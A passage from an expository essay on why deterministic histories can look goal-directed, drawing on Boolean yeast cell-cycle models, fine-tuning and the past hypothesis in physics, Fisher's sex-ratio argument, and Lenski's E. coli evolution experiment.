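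The model's ability to recover from disturbances strengthens the impression of purpose. Davidich and Bornholdt switched a single node to its opposite value partway through the division sequence, and the model still reached G1 in 81 of 100 cases. One reader of Walker's essay concluded that a biological attractor is best understood as the goal that organises the small-scale dynamics. Another reader, Jim Akerlund, thought her paragraph on yeast would apply just as well to a burning match.

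But the diagram shows convergence on rest, not on division. If the model starts with only Slp1, Cdc25 and PP on, the state that follows the worked update above, it reaches G1 in two steps. This counts as a success in the basin share, even though a cell that took this short cut would never have copied its DNA.

Li and colleagues therefore measured separately how much the trajectories share a route. For each starting state, they counted how many of the 2,048 trajectories use each arrow along its path, then averaged the counts. The mean of these averages over all starting states was 743 for the yeast network. Random networks with the same number of nodes and the same number of each kind of link averaged 124, and only 0.25% of them reached 743.

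The large basin is much less unusual. About 10% of the random networks had one at least as big as the yeast network's, so the fact that 86% of the states end in one place is, on its own, little reason to think the network is special. For fission yeast, Davidich and Bornholdt report that the largest basin in 1,000 random networks averaged about 40% of the states, and they suggest that evolution may have enlarged the real one. But without the spread around that average, we can't tell how rare the real network's 74% is. Some of the convergence may also result from the division sequence itself. *Function Constrains Network Architecture and Dynamics* reports that requiring a network to produce a sequence that long is enough to make its trajectories converge more.

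### The same sequence with different basins

The fission yeast network has more links than it needs for a normal division. Marshall and colleagues describe a "backbone", the smallest set of links that reproduces the division sequence exactly. The other links affect how the network behaves from other starting states, and therefore affect the size of the basin of attraction.

An observer who watched only undisturbed divisions could not distinguish the backbone from the full network, since both pass through the same states in the same order. The same problem arose with the swap and the addition, and here it arises in a model of a real organism. To tell the networks apart, the observer would have to disturb the cell or know how the proteins are linked.

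Li and colleagues also removed the 34 links of the budding yeast network one at a time. Most removals changed the size of the largest basin only a little, but random networks were similarly stable. When started from the start signal, only 14 of the 34 damaged networks (41%) still reached G1. A removal can therefore leave the largest basin almost intact while the starting state that matters most to the cell no longer leads to G1. *Function Constrains Network Architecture and Dynamics* likewise finds the real network less robust to rewiring than comparable networks.

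### Which starts should count

Giving all 1,024 states equal weight is a choice, and it affects the results. A normally dividing fission yeast cell passes through ten of these states. If we weight just those ten equally, every start leads to G1, so the basin share rises to 100%, while the fall in entropy shrinks from 8.85 bits to 3.32, even though the network is the same. Weighting all states equally includes combinations that a living cell may never enter, such as every protein being on at once. Ideally, the weights would reflect how often real disturbances put cells into each state, but nobody has supplied those weights for this model.

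Single-node errors are probably closer to what cells face, but the model recovers from them less often at rest than the figure of 81 in 100 suggests. If we switch off Ste9, Rum1 or Wee1/Mik1 in a resting cell, or switch on Cdc25, the model stays in the new state. All four of these states are in the published list of attractors. The model returns to G1 after the other six of the ten possible errors. Marshall and colleagues report that holding those four nodes at their resting values makes every starting state lead to G1.

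The tie rule explains this. While Ste9 or Rum1 is on, the complex stays off and the other short-lived nodes switch off. Nothing then acts on Ste9, Rum1, Wee1/Mik1 or Cdc25, so each keeps its current value. The twelve fixed states are all the combinations in which Ste9, Rum1 or both are on, Wee1/Mik1 and Cdc25 are each on or off, and every other node is off. A real cell that lost its Ste9 might well make more, so many of the small attractors may be products of the model. *Majority Rules with Random Tie-Breaking in Boolean Gene Regulatory Networks* studies the budding yeast network with ties settled at random. With two activating links added, that network has a single attractor.

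The order of updates matters too, since real proteins don't all change at the same instant. A fixed state stays fixed in any order, because no node in it is due to change, but cycles and basins can depend on the order. If we update the fission yeast nodes one at a time, in the order of the table above, using the latest values each time, the three-state cycle disappears and all three of its states go to G1. This seems to improve convergence, but the same order also stops the cell from dividing, because Start switches itself off before SK can react, and the model goes straight back to rest.

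Some such changes do no damage. Li and colleagues got similar results when they gave different links different speeds. When they made inhibition ten times as strong as activation and let proteins last longer, the G1 basin grew to 90%.

Both models also keep outside conditions fixed until a trajectory ends. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Biological computations*, object to describing cells by attractors because the inputs to living systems change continuously, so a cell may never reach the attractor that its current inputs would lead to. Cells also have checkpoints that halt the cycle when something is wrong. When Li and colleagues used a DNA damage checkpoint as the stop signal in a fuller version of their model, 99.8% of starting states led to the state in which the cell waits at that checkpoint. A single signal can therefore change the cell's apparent goal, if that goal is taken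 to be the attractor.

The best evidence for the fission yeast model comes from cells that lack particular genes. Davidich and Bornholdt (2013), in *Boolean Network Model Predicts Knockout Mutant Phenotypes of Fission Yeast*, found that the model correctly predicts whether many known mutants can survive. This supports the links in the model, but it supports the basin sizes only indirectly, because removing a gene changes the rule the cell follows, whereas basin sizes describe where different starting states lead under a single rule.

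### Which coarse-grainings reveal convergence?

Reducing the amount of a protein in a living cell to on or off is already a coarse-graining. Davidich and Bornholdt also dropped 47 rate constants that a more detailed model of the same cell cycle had needed. The convergence therefore appeared in a description that left out most of the chemistry.

Simon DeDeo, who was finishing a set of lectures on coarse-graining for the Santa Fe Institute, found this surprising. In a comment on Walker's essay, he wrote that physicists usually invoke coarse-graining to explain how patterns disappear. Once we lose track of fine details, trajectories spread out, as the second law of thermodynamics leads us to expect. In the yeast network, coarse-graining seems to do the opposite. DeDeo asked which coarse-grainings yield goal-directed behaviour, what they have in common, and which systems coarse-grain in this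 way. Walker replied that she would play around with his suggestions, but she didn't offer an answer.

DeDeo's own example of blurring was a process with random steps, observed only at long intervals. It settles into the same equilibrium wherever it began. That is also convergence in a sense, since the start no longer matters, but the equilibrium is a broad spread of possible states, whereas different starts in the yeast model lead to a single state. To reveal apparent goals, a coarse-graining therefore has to both erase the past and leave a narrow range of outcomes.

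Describing the yeast model even more coarsely gives part of an answer. If we report only whether the model is in the G1 resting state, almost every start counts as "not resting", so the starting entropy is just 0.01 bits. At the end, 74.4% of the runs are resting, which gives 0.82 bits. The entropy has risen, although the network and its basins are unchanged. A description can show the narrowing only if it distinguishes the starts from one another. If we put all 1,024 states into one macrostate, the basin share is 100% but the entropy doesn't fall, because every run starts and ends in that macrostate.

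Merging only some of the outcomes can be reasonable. A biologist might care only whether the complex that drives division is off, as it is in all twelve fixed states. Together these attract 816 of the 1,024 starting states, or 79.7%.

A useful description also needs variables whose next values depend mainly on one another, as with the gases in the last section. Davidich and Bornholdt give a reason to think that on and off meet this condition. In the detailed model, graphs of protein activity over time are almost rectangular. The proteins spend most of their time either fully active or inactive, and the chemistry itself switches them quickly between the two, so ignoring the values in between loses little.

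Other simple summaries of the same ten nodes have no such basis. Suppose an observer records only the number of nodes that are on. The resting state has three on, and so does the state with only Slp1, Cdc25 and PP on. After one step the resting state still has three on, but the other state has four, so an observer who knows only that three nodes are on can't predict the next count.

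## Why a single deterministic history can look designed

Measuring the yeast network's convergence meant starting it in all 1,024 of its states. A real cell has only one past.

Someone who has only the one history might reason as follows:

1. The law is deterministic, so the first microstate fixes all the later ones.
2. The history ends in something useful or striking, such as a cell that is ready to grow.
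3. The first microstate therefore settled in advance that this would happen.
4. There were vastly many other possible first microstates, and each would have produced a different history.
5. So either somebody chose the right one, or it came about by an extraordinary coincidence.

Frankel (2020), in *Constructing a theory of life*, describes a popular version of this idea as the standard story, in which the initial conditions of the universe encoded the reader's fate and were "mysteriously fine-tuned so that life, you, and this article could arise". The physicist Lee Smolin complains in Edge's *Think About Nature* that physicists who explain things this way push every question of detail back to the Big Bang.

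The last step of the reasoning does not follow from the one before it. Under a reversible law, different initial microstates lead to different histories, but all those histories may still end with a cell at rest. The same reasoning would also apply to a bowl of cold soup, because its present microstate required an exact beginning of the universe just as much as the cell's did, yet nobody suspects that the universe began as it did in order to produce the soup.

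Walker and Davies object to this style of explanation for a different reason. They think it amounts to saying that the world is as it is because it was as it was. We could pick any final state, such as a living organism, run the law backwards, and call the resulting initial state the explanation. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, we would have to specify that initial state to arbitrarily high precision.

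They also argue that a well-chosen start would not be enough, because the laws would have to be chosen too. Their example is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. A row of four cells has 16 states, so all the rules together produce at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 histories. There are about 57 trillion ways to list some or all of the 16 states in order without repeats. The rules therefore allow fewer than one in ten billion of the conceivable orderings, and the share shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer. Their remark about intelligent design rests on this calculation, because if life requires one particular ordering of states, somebody would have to select the laws with extraordinary care.

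The count is right, but it applies equally to every ordering, including those in which nothing of interest happens. It shows that laws are restrictive. To show that life needs specially selected laws, we would have to know how many of the permitted histories contain life, and the calculation doesn't give that number. Walker and Davies add that the result also holds for orderings of macrostates, but life could presumably have arisen through any of a huge number of such orderings.

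### A gas that gathers

Some histories depend on an exact starting state. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all of them are in the left half is $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Suppose we start them there, let them spread through the box, and then reverse every velocity at the same instant. Each molecule retraces its path, and the gas gathers in the left half again.

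In *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior*, Lebowitz (2007) quotes William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who in 1874 imagined that if every motion in a waterfall were reversed, the burst bubbles of foam at the bottom would reunite and descend into the water. Lebowitz also shows a computer simulation by Levesque and Verlet in which 900 particles mix until the program reverses their velocities, then return exactly to where they began. The program used whole-number arithmetic, so rounding errors could not disturb the particles on the way back.

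Someone who arrived at the moment of reversal would see an unremarkable, evenly spread gas. Then all the molecules would move into one half of the box, and their movement would look planned.

A tiny disturbance can keep a reversed gas from returning to its starting state. In simulations described in *On the Arrow of Time* (2010), particles spread from half of an interval into the whole of it, and the program then reversed their motion. Without disturbances they always returned, provided the computer was precise enough. When the program changed the velocities at random by less than a millionth after each collision, the particles could return only if there were fewer than 16 of them. *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Behavior* compares the "perfect aiming" that the reversed gas requires to a puzzle in which the player must steer a small metal ball into one small spot.

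The same disturbance has no visible effect on a gas that is spreading out, because it moves the gas to a neighbouring microstate, and from nearly all neighbouring microstates the gas still spreads out. By Liouville's theorem, a set of microstates in classical mechanics keeps the same volume as it evolves, where volume replaces the count used for a finite system. The starting microstates that lead to every molecule being on the left after ten seconds evolve into the set of all microstates with every molecule on the left. The two sets therefore have the same volume, and the share of starting microstates from which the gas gathers on the left after ten seconds is exactly $2^{-100}$.

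A marble in a bowl behaves differently from the reversed gas. If we flick it on the way down, it takes another route but still comes to rest at the bottom. The fission yeast model likewise recovered from most single errors. Yet a complete record of the marble's path, or the cell's, would be just as exact as a record of the reversed gas.

We can measure the difference by the number of bits needed to pick out the starts that work, which is $-\log_2$ of their share. For the gathering gas this is 100 bits. For the fission yeast model, where 74.4% of starts lead to rest, it is 0.43 bits, although a full description of the starting state takes 10. A record of a single run contains all ten bits, but we can't tell that most of them made no difference to the ending without comparing other starts. A practical way to do this is to disturb a run halfway through, which puts the system into a state that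 belongs to a different history.

### Causes that seem to come afterwards

The physicist Neiman (2018), in *Fine-tuning and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, sets out three conditions for a genuine fine-tuning problem:

- The outcome has some striking property that is easy to state.
- Slight changes at the more fundamental level would destroy that property.
- The setup that produces it doesn't look special at the fundamental level, so we can't describe what is special about it without mentioning the outcome.

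The reversed gas meets all three. At the moment of reversal, its particles' positions and velocities look random, but they are special because they will make the gas gather later. Neiman therefore describes fine-tuning as an "apparent reversal of causality", like a film of a broken egg putting itself back together.

Neiman uses living things as an example from the history of science. An animal may be good at running, but the vast majority of ways to arrange its atoms would produce something dead and good at nothing. Before Darwin and Wallace, nobody could say what was special about the living arrangement without using words like "running". Organisms seemed to have purposes in a world that otherwise contained only causes. Darwin and Wallace solved the problem with natural selection, which explains these apparent purposes by causes that acted on the organism's ancestors.

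The condition about description adds to the definition of fine-tuning used so far. A gas that *starts* with all its molecules on the left is just as rare as one that is about to gather there, but we can describe the first fully without mentioning anything that happens later. Neiman considers that kind of rarity simply a fact about the world that needn't trouble anyone.

### Choosing histories by how they end

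When we know how a system ended up, its initial state can seem tuned to produce that outcome even if it wasn't. In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, Brownstein (2025) argues that choosing the final state of a deterministic theory also determines its initial state, which is then fine-tuned. The initial state contains information about the future and can't tolerate small changes. Brownstein uses this in a speculative case for the view that conscious experience influences matter. If we ignore that influence but consider only histories in which people end up talking about their experiences, its effects will supposedly appear as unexplained coincidences in the particles' starting positions.

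The point about selection doesn't depend on the theory of consciousness, but it holds only in some cases. Under a reversible law, exactly one starting state leads to a given final microstate, whether the system is a soup or a brain. If we choose a final macrostate instead, the restriction on the start depends on how many starts lead there. A marble that ends at the bottom could have started anywhere inside the rim, whereas choosing histories in which the gas gathers on the left rules out all but about one start in $10^{30}$.

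Selection can also create a pattern that misleads us about what would have happened otherwise. Price and Wharton (2024), in *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts*, adapt an old puzzle in which you and Death each decide whether to travel to Damascus or Aleppo. If you both choose the same city, you die. Anyone who interviews only survivors will find that they all went to the city Death didn't visit, as though people had an uncanny ability to avoid him. But Death's choice didn't depend on theirs, so a survivor would be wrong to conclude that he would have switched cities if she had.

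Physicists and biologists who study the history of life are survivors in this sense, since nobody exists to study a history without observers. The fact that our past led to us is therefore no evidence of whether other pasts would have led to us too.

Physicists sometimes object to a theory because it needs a fine-tuned initial state. Superdeterminism, for example, tries to explain certain correlations between distant quantum measurements by supposing that the particles and the experimenters' choices of what to measure have common causes in the past. According to *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?* (2020), this requires an atypical, fine-tuned initial state of the universe, and "a witty god" is one of the available explanations for such a state.

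In *Populating the Landscape*, Hawking and Hertog give up the single history. They write that working forwards from one initial state leaves two options. One is to assume a carefully tuned beginning, "as if prescribed by an outside agency". The other is eternal inflation, which they think prevents predictions about what a typical observer would see. They propose using quantum theory to give every possible history of the universe a probability, then keeping the histories that fit what we observe now. For instance, they select histories with three large dimensions of space instead of trying to predict that number. Since this method selects by outcome, it doesn't show that most beginnings lead to a universe like ours. Hawking and Hertog come closer to claiming convergence when they argue that the state of the universe at late times probably doesn't depend on any initial state. But their proposal,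 in which histories have no boundary in the past, also needs assumptions. *No-boundary prescriptions in Lorentzian quantum cosmology* (2019) points out that physicists still have to decide which mathematical conditions best describe the absence of a boundary.

### Does convergence only move the tuning?

Convergence explains why the marble's exact starting point didn't matter, but not why there was a bowl. It depends on the laws, the structure of the system and a supply of order. If any of these needs tuning, that tuning still has to be explained.

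The laws of physics are an obvious candidate for explaining why a history looks designed. In *On the Arrow of Time and Organized Complexity in the Universe*, Okamoto (2026) proposes that the constants of physics are tuned for a law by which organised complexity increases, and considers this more plausible than tuning for life because the law has a mathematical definition. But the proposal changes only what the constants are tuned for, and they remain just as finely tuned. Walker and Davies point out a similar regress in the idea that further laws govern how the laws change, since those further laws would also need explaining.

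Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, offers a way to check whether a set of laws already contains the design. Symmetries in the laws account for the regular shapes of crystals and planets, but a bacterium appears designed, she writes, because many different parts coordinate to perform an overall function. It also transforms other things with remarkable accuracy and keeps its ability to do so. She calls anything this reliable a constructor, and a catalyst is a rough example. This reliability is a form of goal-directedness, but one run is not enough to show it, because a constructor must produce the right result for every input its task allows.

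Her test concerns what the laws let simple ingredients do. "Generic resources" are things that exist in effectively unlimited numbers, which on the early Earth meant light, water, simple catalysts and small organic molecules. Laws contain no design of biological adaptations if they meet two conditions:

- Generic resources can perform only a few physically simple tasks, and only with limited accuracy.
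- Generic resources acting on one another alone can never produce a good approximation to a constructor for anything more complicated.

A law would not count as no-design if it made bacteria form spontaneously from water and small molecules, if its forces happened to copy the arrangement of a bacterium's atoms onto raw materials, or if it allowed only mutations that were improvements. The physicist Eugene Wigner claimed that accurate self-reproduction requires laws tailored to the purpose. Marletto argues that no-design laws allow it as long as they let physical systems carry digital information, meaning states that can be copied and changed into one another.

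This is a good answer to the suspicion that the laws must contain a blueprint for life. Marletto separates that suspicion from the observation that life would be impossible if some constants were slightly different, because such changes would also prevent many things unrelated to life. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) goes further and argues that life is fine-tuned to the universe, rather than the reverse. But Marletto's result is about what *can* happen. She thinks this is the right question because the theory of evolution explains how organisms can have arisen without a designer. Her result leaves open what share of starting conditions would produce organisms, which determines whether our own start was a fluke.

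### The marble's special start

The objection is strongest when it concerns the beginning. The calculation for the gas applies to any isolated system. For any outcome, the share of starts that lead to it at a given time equals its share of all possible states, so no law of this kind can send most starts into a small macrostate. *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning* (2010) applies the theorem to cosmology and concludes that no theory of how the early universe behaved can make the present universe less finely tuned. According to *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (2014), new physics can't turn unnatural histories into natural ones, although adding variables can change the calculation.

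The marble seems to break this rule only because we have ignored the bowl and the air. Suppose a 5-gram marble starts 5 centimetres above the bottom. By the time it stops, friction has turned about 0.0025 joules into heat, which at room temperature raises the entropy by about $8.5 \times 10^{17}$ bits. The macrostate "marble at the bottom, everything else very slightly warmer" therefore contains about $2^{8.5 \times 10^{17}}$ times as many microstates as "marble near the rim". If we picked a state at random from all those with the same total energy, we would almost certainly find the marble at the bottom.

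So the marble needs no luck to reach the bottom. Its start near the rim does need explaining, and by the measure that gave 100 bits for the gas, that start was special by $8.5 \times 10^{17}$ bits. Presumably somebody lifted the marble there, using energy from food. The food got its energy from sunlight, and the Sun formed from a cloud of gas that had not yet collapsed. Each step back leads to another state of lower entropy, until we reach the early universe.

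### The past hypothesis

If we work backwards from the present without assuming a special beginning, and give every possible microstate equal weight, we get the past badly wrong. Suppose we look into the box and find 70 of the 100 molecules on the left. In most microstates that fit this description, the molecules will soon spread out more evenly, so we correctly predict that the gas will even out. But reversing all the velocities in one of these microstates gives another with 70 molecules on the left. For every microstate that is about to even out, there is therefore one that has just come from an even spread. The same counting implies that the gas was also more even a minute ago, and that the 70 are a passing fluctuation.

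With equal weights, the chance of finding exactly 70 molecules on the left is about $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$, while the chance that all 100 were there at some given earlier moment is $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Given that we find 70 on the left, the probability that all 100 were there at that earlier moment is therefore at most about one in $3 \times 10^{25}$. We would have to conclude this even if we remembered releasing the gas from the left half, because by the same counting, our memory would be a fluctuation too.

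*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) calls this a "disastrous retrodiction" and gives the example of someone who remembers that their ice cream used to be more frozen. Counting microstates makes that past very unlikely, along with nearly everything else we remember. The extreme case is the Boltzmann brain, a thinker that forms by chance out of chaos, with false memories. If we keep the equal weights, assuming that entropy was low in the past only adds a further improbability to the improbable present, as *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) explains. The same paper argues that the standard case for Boltzmann brains contradicts itself. The case does undermine itself in at least one way, since our reasons for believing the laws of physics are records of past experiments, and it implies that those records are probably false.

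Under the past hypothesis, we consider only histories that began in a macrostate of very low entropy, and spread the probabilities over the microstates within it. If all 100 molecules began on the left, we should expect to find 70 there partway through. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits the name to the philosopher David Albert and describes the hypothesis as one of two parts of a common view of why time seems to have a direction. The other part is a way of weighting histories that treats past and future alike.

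The evidence for this beginning comes from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. It is almost the same in every direction, so matter must have been spread very evenly. An even spread means high entropy for a gas in a box, but over cosmic distances it means low entropy, because gravity pulls matter into clumps. But the hypothesis also assumes that reasoning about gases in boxes works for the universe as a whole, which *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) lists as a separate condition the hypothesis must meet.

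*Nanothermodynamics* (2026) concludes that the usual appeal to special initial conditions can't fully resolve the puzzle about reversibility, at least for the one-dimensional model of magnetic spins it simulates. After more than 65 million steps, the model retraced its path exactly, as expected. But its entropy also fell whenever the simulation switched from irreversible rules to reversible ones, without any specially prepared start. Since this effect depends on changing the rules partway through, it is hard to know what it implies for a universe whose laws stay the same.

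Critics also ask whether the past hypothesis explains anything. According to Physics Today's *time laws and the future of cosmology*, the hypothesis "replaces one mystery with another", and it is unclear what an improbable beginning means when there is only one universe. Neiman replies that a low-entropy beginning isn't a fine-tuning problem, because we can describe it simply as smooth and even, without mentioning the rabbits that appeared billions of years later.

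Neiman's reply about how the beginning of the universe differs from the reversed gas seems right. If we disturbed a few molecules of the early universe, matter would still clump and stars would still burn, but the same disturbance would stop the gas from gathering. Convergence anywhere does depend on a special beginning, as the objection says, but that beginning is a macrostate containing an enormous number of microstates, and we can describe it without mentioning cells or people.

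Nobody knows what share of those microstates lead to life, and we have only one universe to judge from. If most of them do, life needed no tuning beyond the low entropy itself, but if only a tiny share do, we have as much reason as before to suspect a tuned start.

Low entropy also cannot explain why a cell's proteins interact in a way that gives one resting state such a large basin, since the same low entropy keeps streams running downhill. The structure need not be very finely tuned. Among the random networks in the budding yeast study, it takes only about 3.3 bits to pick out a basin as large as the real one, and about 8.6 bits to pick out a route to rest that is as strongly shared. These figures are for a cell that already makes the proteins, and natural selection is the main candidate for explaining how such cells came about without a designer.

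## What repeated histories show in evolution

Suppose that in each of two yeast strains, one division in ten goes wrong, for example because a protein switches off at the wrong moment. Cells of the first strain recover 81% of the time, as the fission yeast model did after single errors, and cells of the second recover 60% of the time. Cells that don't recover die, so the first strain loses 1.9% of its cells at each division and the second loses 4%. After 100 divisions, the ratio of the first strain to the second will have grown 8.7-fold.

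Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. It involves no foresight, and nobody has to choose the resting state as a target. Cells that returned to rest left descendants, so most cells alive today descend from ancestors whose proteins interacted in a way that returned them to rest.

Selection explains only part of where convergence comes from. It acts on things that already reproduce, so it can't explain the first reproducers, and marbles, rivers and ice converge without ancestors. Some of a cell's convergence may also arise without selection, as the large basins of some random networks suggest. A history of selection explains why cells have the network they have, but the network's links and thresholds explain how it returns a disturbed cell to rest. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*,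 similarly separates how intricate living structures arose, which many writers credit Darwin with explaining, from how those structures come to behave as if they had goals.

### Why males and females are about equally common

Selection can make a whole population converge, as well as the cells within it. The standard example is the sex ratio, which was first used as an argument for design. In 1710 John Arbuthnot published a table of London christenings in which boys outnumbered girls in every one of 82 years. He calculated that if each birth were a fair coin toss, the chance of this would be less than $(1/2)^{82}$, and concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs". Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* recounts how the mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli replied by showing that a coin with an 18/35 chance of a boy would fit the records well. But Bernoulli's coin doesn't explain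 why the odds are so close to even.

The biologist R. A. Fisher gave the best-known answer in 1930, although Carl Düsing had worked out much of it in 1884. The argument starts from the fact that every child has one father and one mother. Suppose a population of 300 females and 100 males produces 1,200 offspring. The average male then has 12 offspring and the average female has 4, so a son gives his parents, on average, three times as many grandchildren as a daughter does. The table compares the number of grandchildren that parents of four can expect in this population and in one of 200 males and 200 females that also produces 1,200 offspring.

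| Children | Grandchildren with three females per male | Grandchildren with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 daughters | 16 | 24 |
| 3 daughters, 1 son | 24 | 24 |
| 2 daughters, 2 sons | 32 | 24 |
| 4 sons | 48 | 24 |

When there are two females per male, a son has on average twice as many offspring as a daughter, so an inherited tendency to have sons spreads. As males become more common, this advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males become the majority, daughters have the advantage for the same reason. Sober points out that the argument does not require monogamy, because the average number of offspring per male stays the same even if a few males father most of the young.

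The right-hand column also shows that once the sexes are equally common, every mix of children does equally well, so half the parents could have only sons and the other half only daughters. Selection pushes the population towards a ratio but does not determine how individual families contribute to it. "Equal numbers" is a macrostate that includes a great many arrangements of families.

### Is an equilibrium a cause?

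Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument to identify a distinct kind of explanation. An equilibrium explanation accounts for a system's present state by showing that a wide range of starting points would have led to it, without identifying the actual one. Fisher's argument lets us explain an even sex ratio without knowing whether the population once had too many females or too many males. Fisher's argument is an accepted scientific explanation, and it works by citing counterfactual pasts.

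Sober thought the explanation was not causal. "There were once too many females, or too many males" doesn't name a cause, and he wrote that "causality abhors an ineliminable disjunction". Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, agrees and adds that such models usually misdescribe the actual causes, for instance by assuming infinite populations and offspring that inherit their parents' strategies perfectly. Rice also rejects a compromise by the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that explaining why a ball ends up at the bottom of a basin does describe the ball's actual route, but very abstractly. Rice argues that if this abstract description explained where the ball ends up, a fuller account of the route ought to explain more, and often it doesn't.

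The best reply, given by Pendergraft in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, is that an equilibrium explanation can contain almost no information about where a system started and still contain a good deal about the forces acting on it. Without those forces, Fisher's argument would show only that various populations end up with equal numbers of males and females, and would not explain why.

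Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, describes a related defence by James Woodward and Jaakko Kuorikoski, who count a factor as causal if changing it would change the outcome. Fisher's argument passes this test, because strictly speaking selection equalises what parents spend on sons and daughters, and the numbers come out equal only if the two cost the same. If a son costs $C_1$ in food and effort and a daughter costs $C_2$, the proportion of sons at equilibrium is

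$$r = \frac{C_2}{C_1 + C_2}.$$

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the equilibrium proportion of sons is one half. If a son takes twice as much as a daughter, the proportion falls to one third. The equilibrium therefore depends on the relative resources each sex requires, whatever the starting sex ratio.

That seems enough to call the explanation causal. But Sober's more important point still holds, because a complete account of the path a population took would not show that other paths lead to the same place. Potochnik makes a similar point about a cup of coffee at room temperature. A detailed history of how it cooled may leave out that any cup would have reached that temperature if it had stood long enough.

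Selection does not always produce this kind of convergence. Pendergraft goes through a model of Sober's in which a population contains two types, and each does better when it is rare. As long as both types are present at the start, so that selection has variation to act on, the population settles at the same mixture. But if each type does better when it is common, the mixture is unstable. A population that starts slightly away from it moves towards containing only one type, and which type depends on the side it started from. Selection operates in both cases, so we can't infer convergence from its presence alone, and it helps to run the same history more than once.

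### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, in identical flasks of broth containing a little glucose. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) explains that every day the experimenters move 1% of each culture into fresh broth, where it grows back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Every 75 days, or roughly 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population. They can later revive the frozen cells and restart a population from that point in its history.

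The twelve populations shared a starting macrostate but differed in details such as which cell happened to mutate on which day. The experiment can therefore test whether details of that size matter. Unlike the runs of the yeast model, it doesn't test widely different starting states.

Repeated histories differ little in some outcomes. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) reports that a typical population's fitness, measured in competition with the ancestral strain, rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations. A typical pair of populations differed by only a few percent. Other outcomes varied more. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. In one flask, two lineages have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations because one is better at using glucose and the other at using the acetate that the cells release.

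How much the flasks resemble one another also depends on how finely we describe them. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026) notes that the twelve populations show substantial parallels in which genes changed over 60,000 generations, but that the exact mutations and their order are hard to predict in evolution experiments generally. The two yeasts in the title, whose cell cycles Li, Davidich and their colleagues modelled, had also adapted in broadly similar ways after 10,000 generations in the laboratory, though the details differed.

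*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which the bacteria's fitness kept rising over 50,000 generations without approaching a maximum. The dozen populations have stayed at about the same fitness as one another, but they have not settled into a common final state the way marbles settle at the bottom of a bowl.

### Citrate, and the replays

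The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, cells in one flask began to grow on it. They became dominant, though cells that couldn't use citrate survived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

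Citrate use might require an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or it might require an ordinary mutation that works only in cells that have already changed in some other way. Researchers could use the frozen samples to test these explanations. If citrate use required only a rare mutation, cells from early in this flask's history should be as likely to produce citrate users as cells from late in it.

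Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the test in 2008. They revived cells from many points in that flask's history and ran three sets of replays. In the first, 72 new populations evolved under the original conditions, and 4 came to use citrate. In the other two, they spread large numbers of cells on plates that offered citrate instead of glucose, and found citrate users in 5 of 340 trials and 8 of 2,800. All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Across these and some further tests, they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations.

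So by generation 20,000 something had changed in this population that made citrate use easier to evolve. In The Scientist's *Evolution loves history*, Lenski called the result perhaps the most "clear-cut demonstration of the role of historical contingency" in evolution. The earlier change can't have spread *because* it would help with citrate, since that benefit came some 11,000 generations later. It also made citrate use possible but not likely, as more than 99% of the replays from early and late founders combined never produced a citrate user.

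Leon and colleagues argue that the lineage also had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition had subsided, because a weak new ability is easily lost while stronger improvements are still spreading.

The microbiologists Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the emphasis on history. They agree that no other flask has produced citrate users in the years since, but when experimenters select for citrate use directly, such mutants arise within 12 to 100 generations. This is a fair warning against treating the ability as almost impossible to evolve, but it doesn't undo the replay result, because direct selection changes the conditions. Lenski's flasks get fresh glucose every morning, and under those conditions the outcome depended on what had happened before.

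*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) points out that "contingency" can mean an unlikely event, or an event that depends on an earlier one and is quite likely once that has occurred. In its experiment, bacteria kept without fresh food for six years showed the second kind of contingency alongside extreme parallelism. Separate populations acquired many of the same mutations, and a later mutation was often useful only to cells that already had an earlier one. If the earlier steps are reliable, a history in which every step depends on previous ones can still come out the same each time, but with citrate the earlier steps were evidently not reliable.

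### Would life turn out the same way again?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the tape of life from an early point, small differences would change the course of evolution, and humans, perhaps even modern vertebrates, might never appear. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, takes nearly the opposite view. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he claims that a replay would lead to more or less the same result, with history altering only minor details.

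Conway Morris argues in *Evolution* (2010) that evolution is as predictable as any other science, relying on cases in which separate lineages evolved the same solution. One is the rotating motor used for swimming, which evolved independently in bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of single-celled organisms without nuclei. Both groups also contain species that evolved to live in extreme heat or very salty water.

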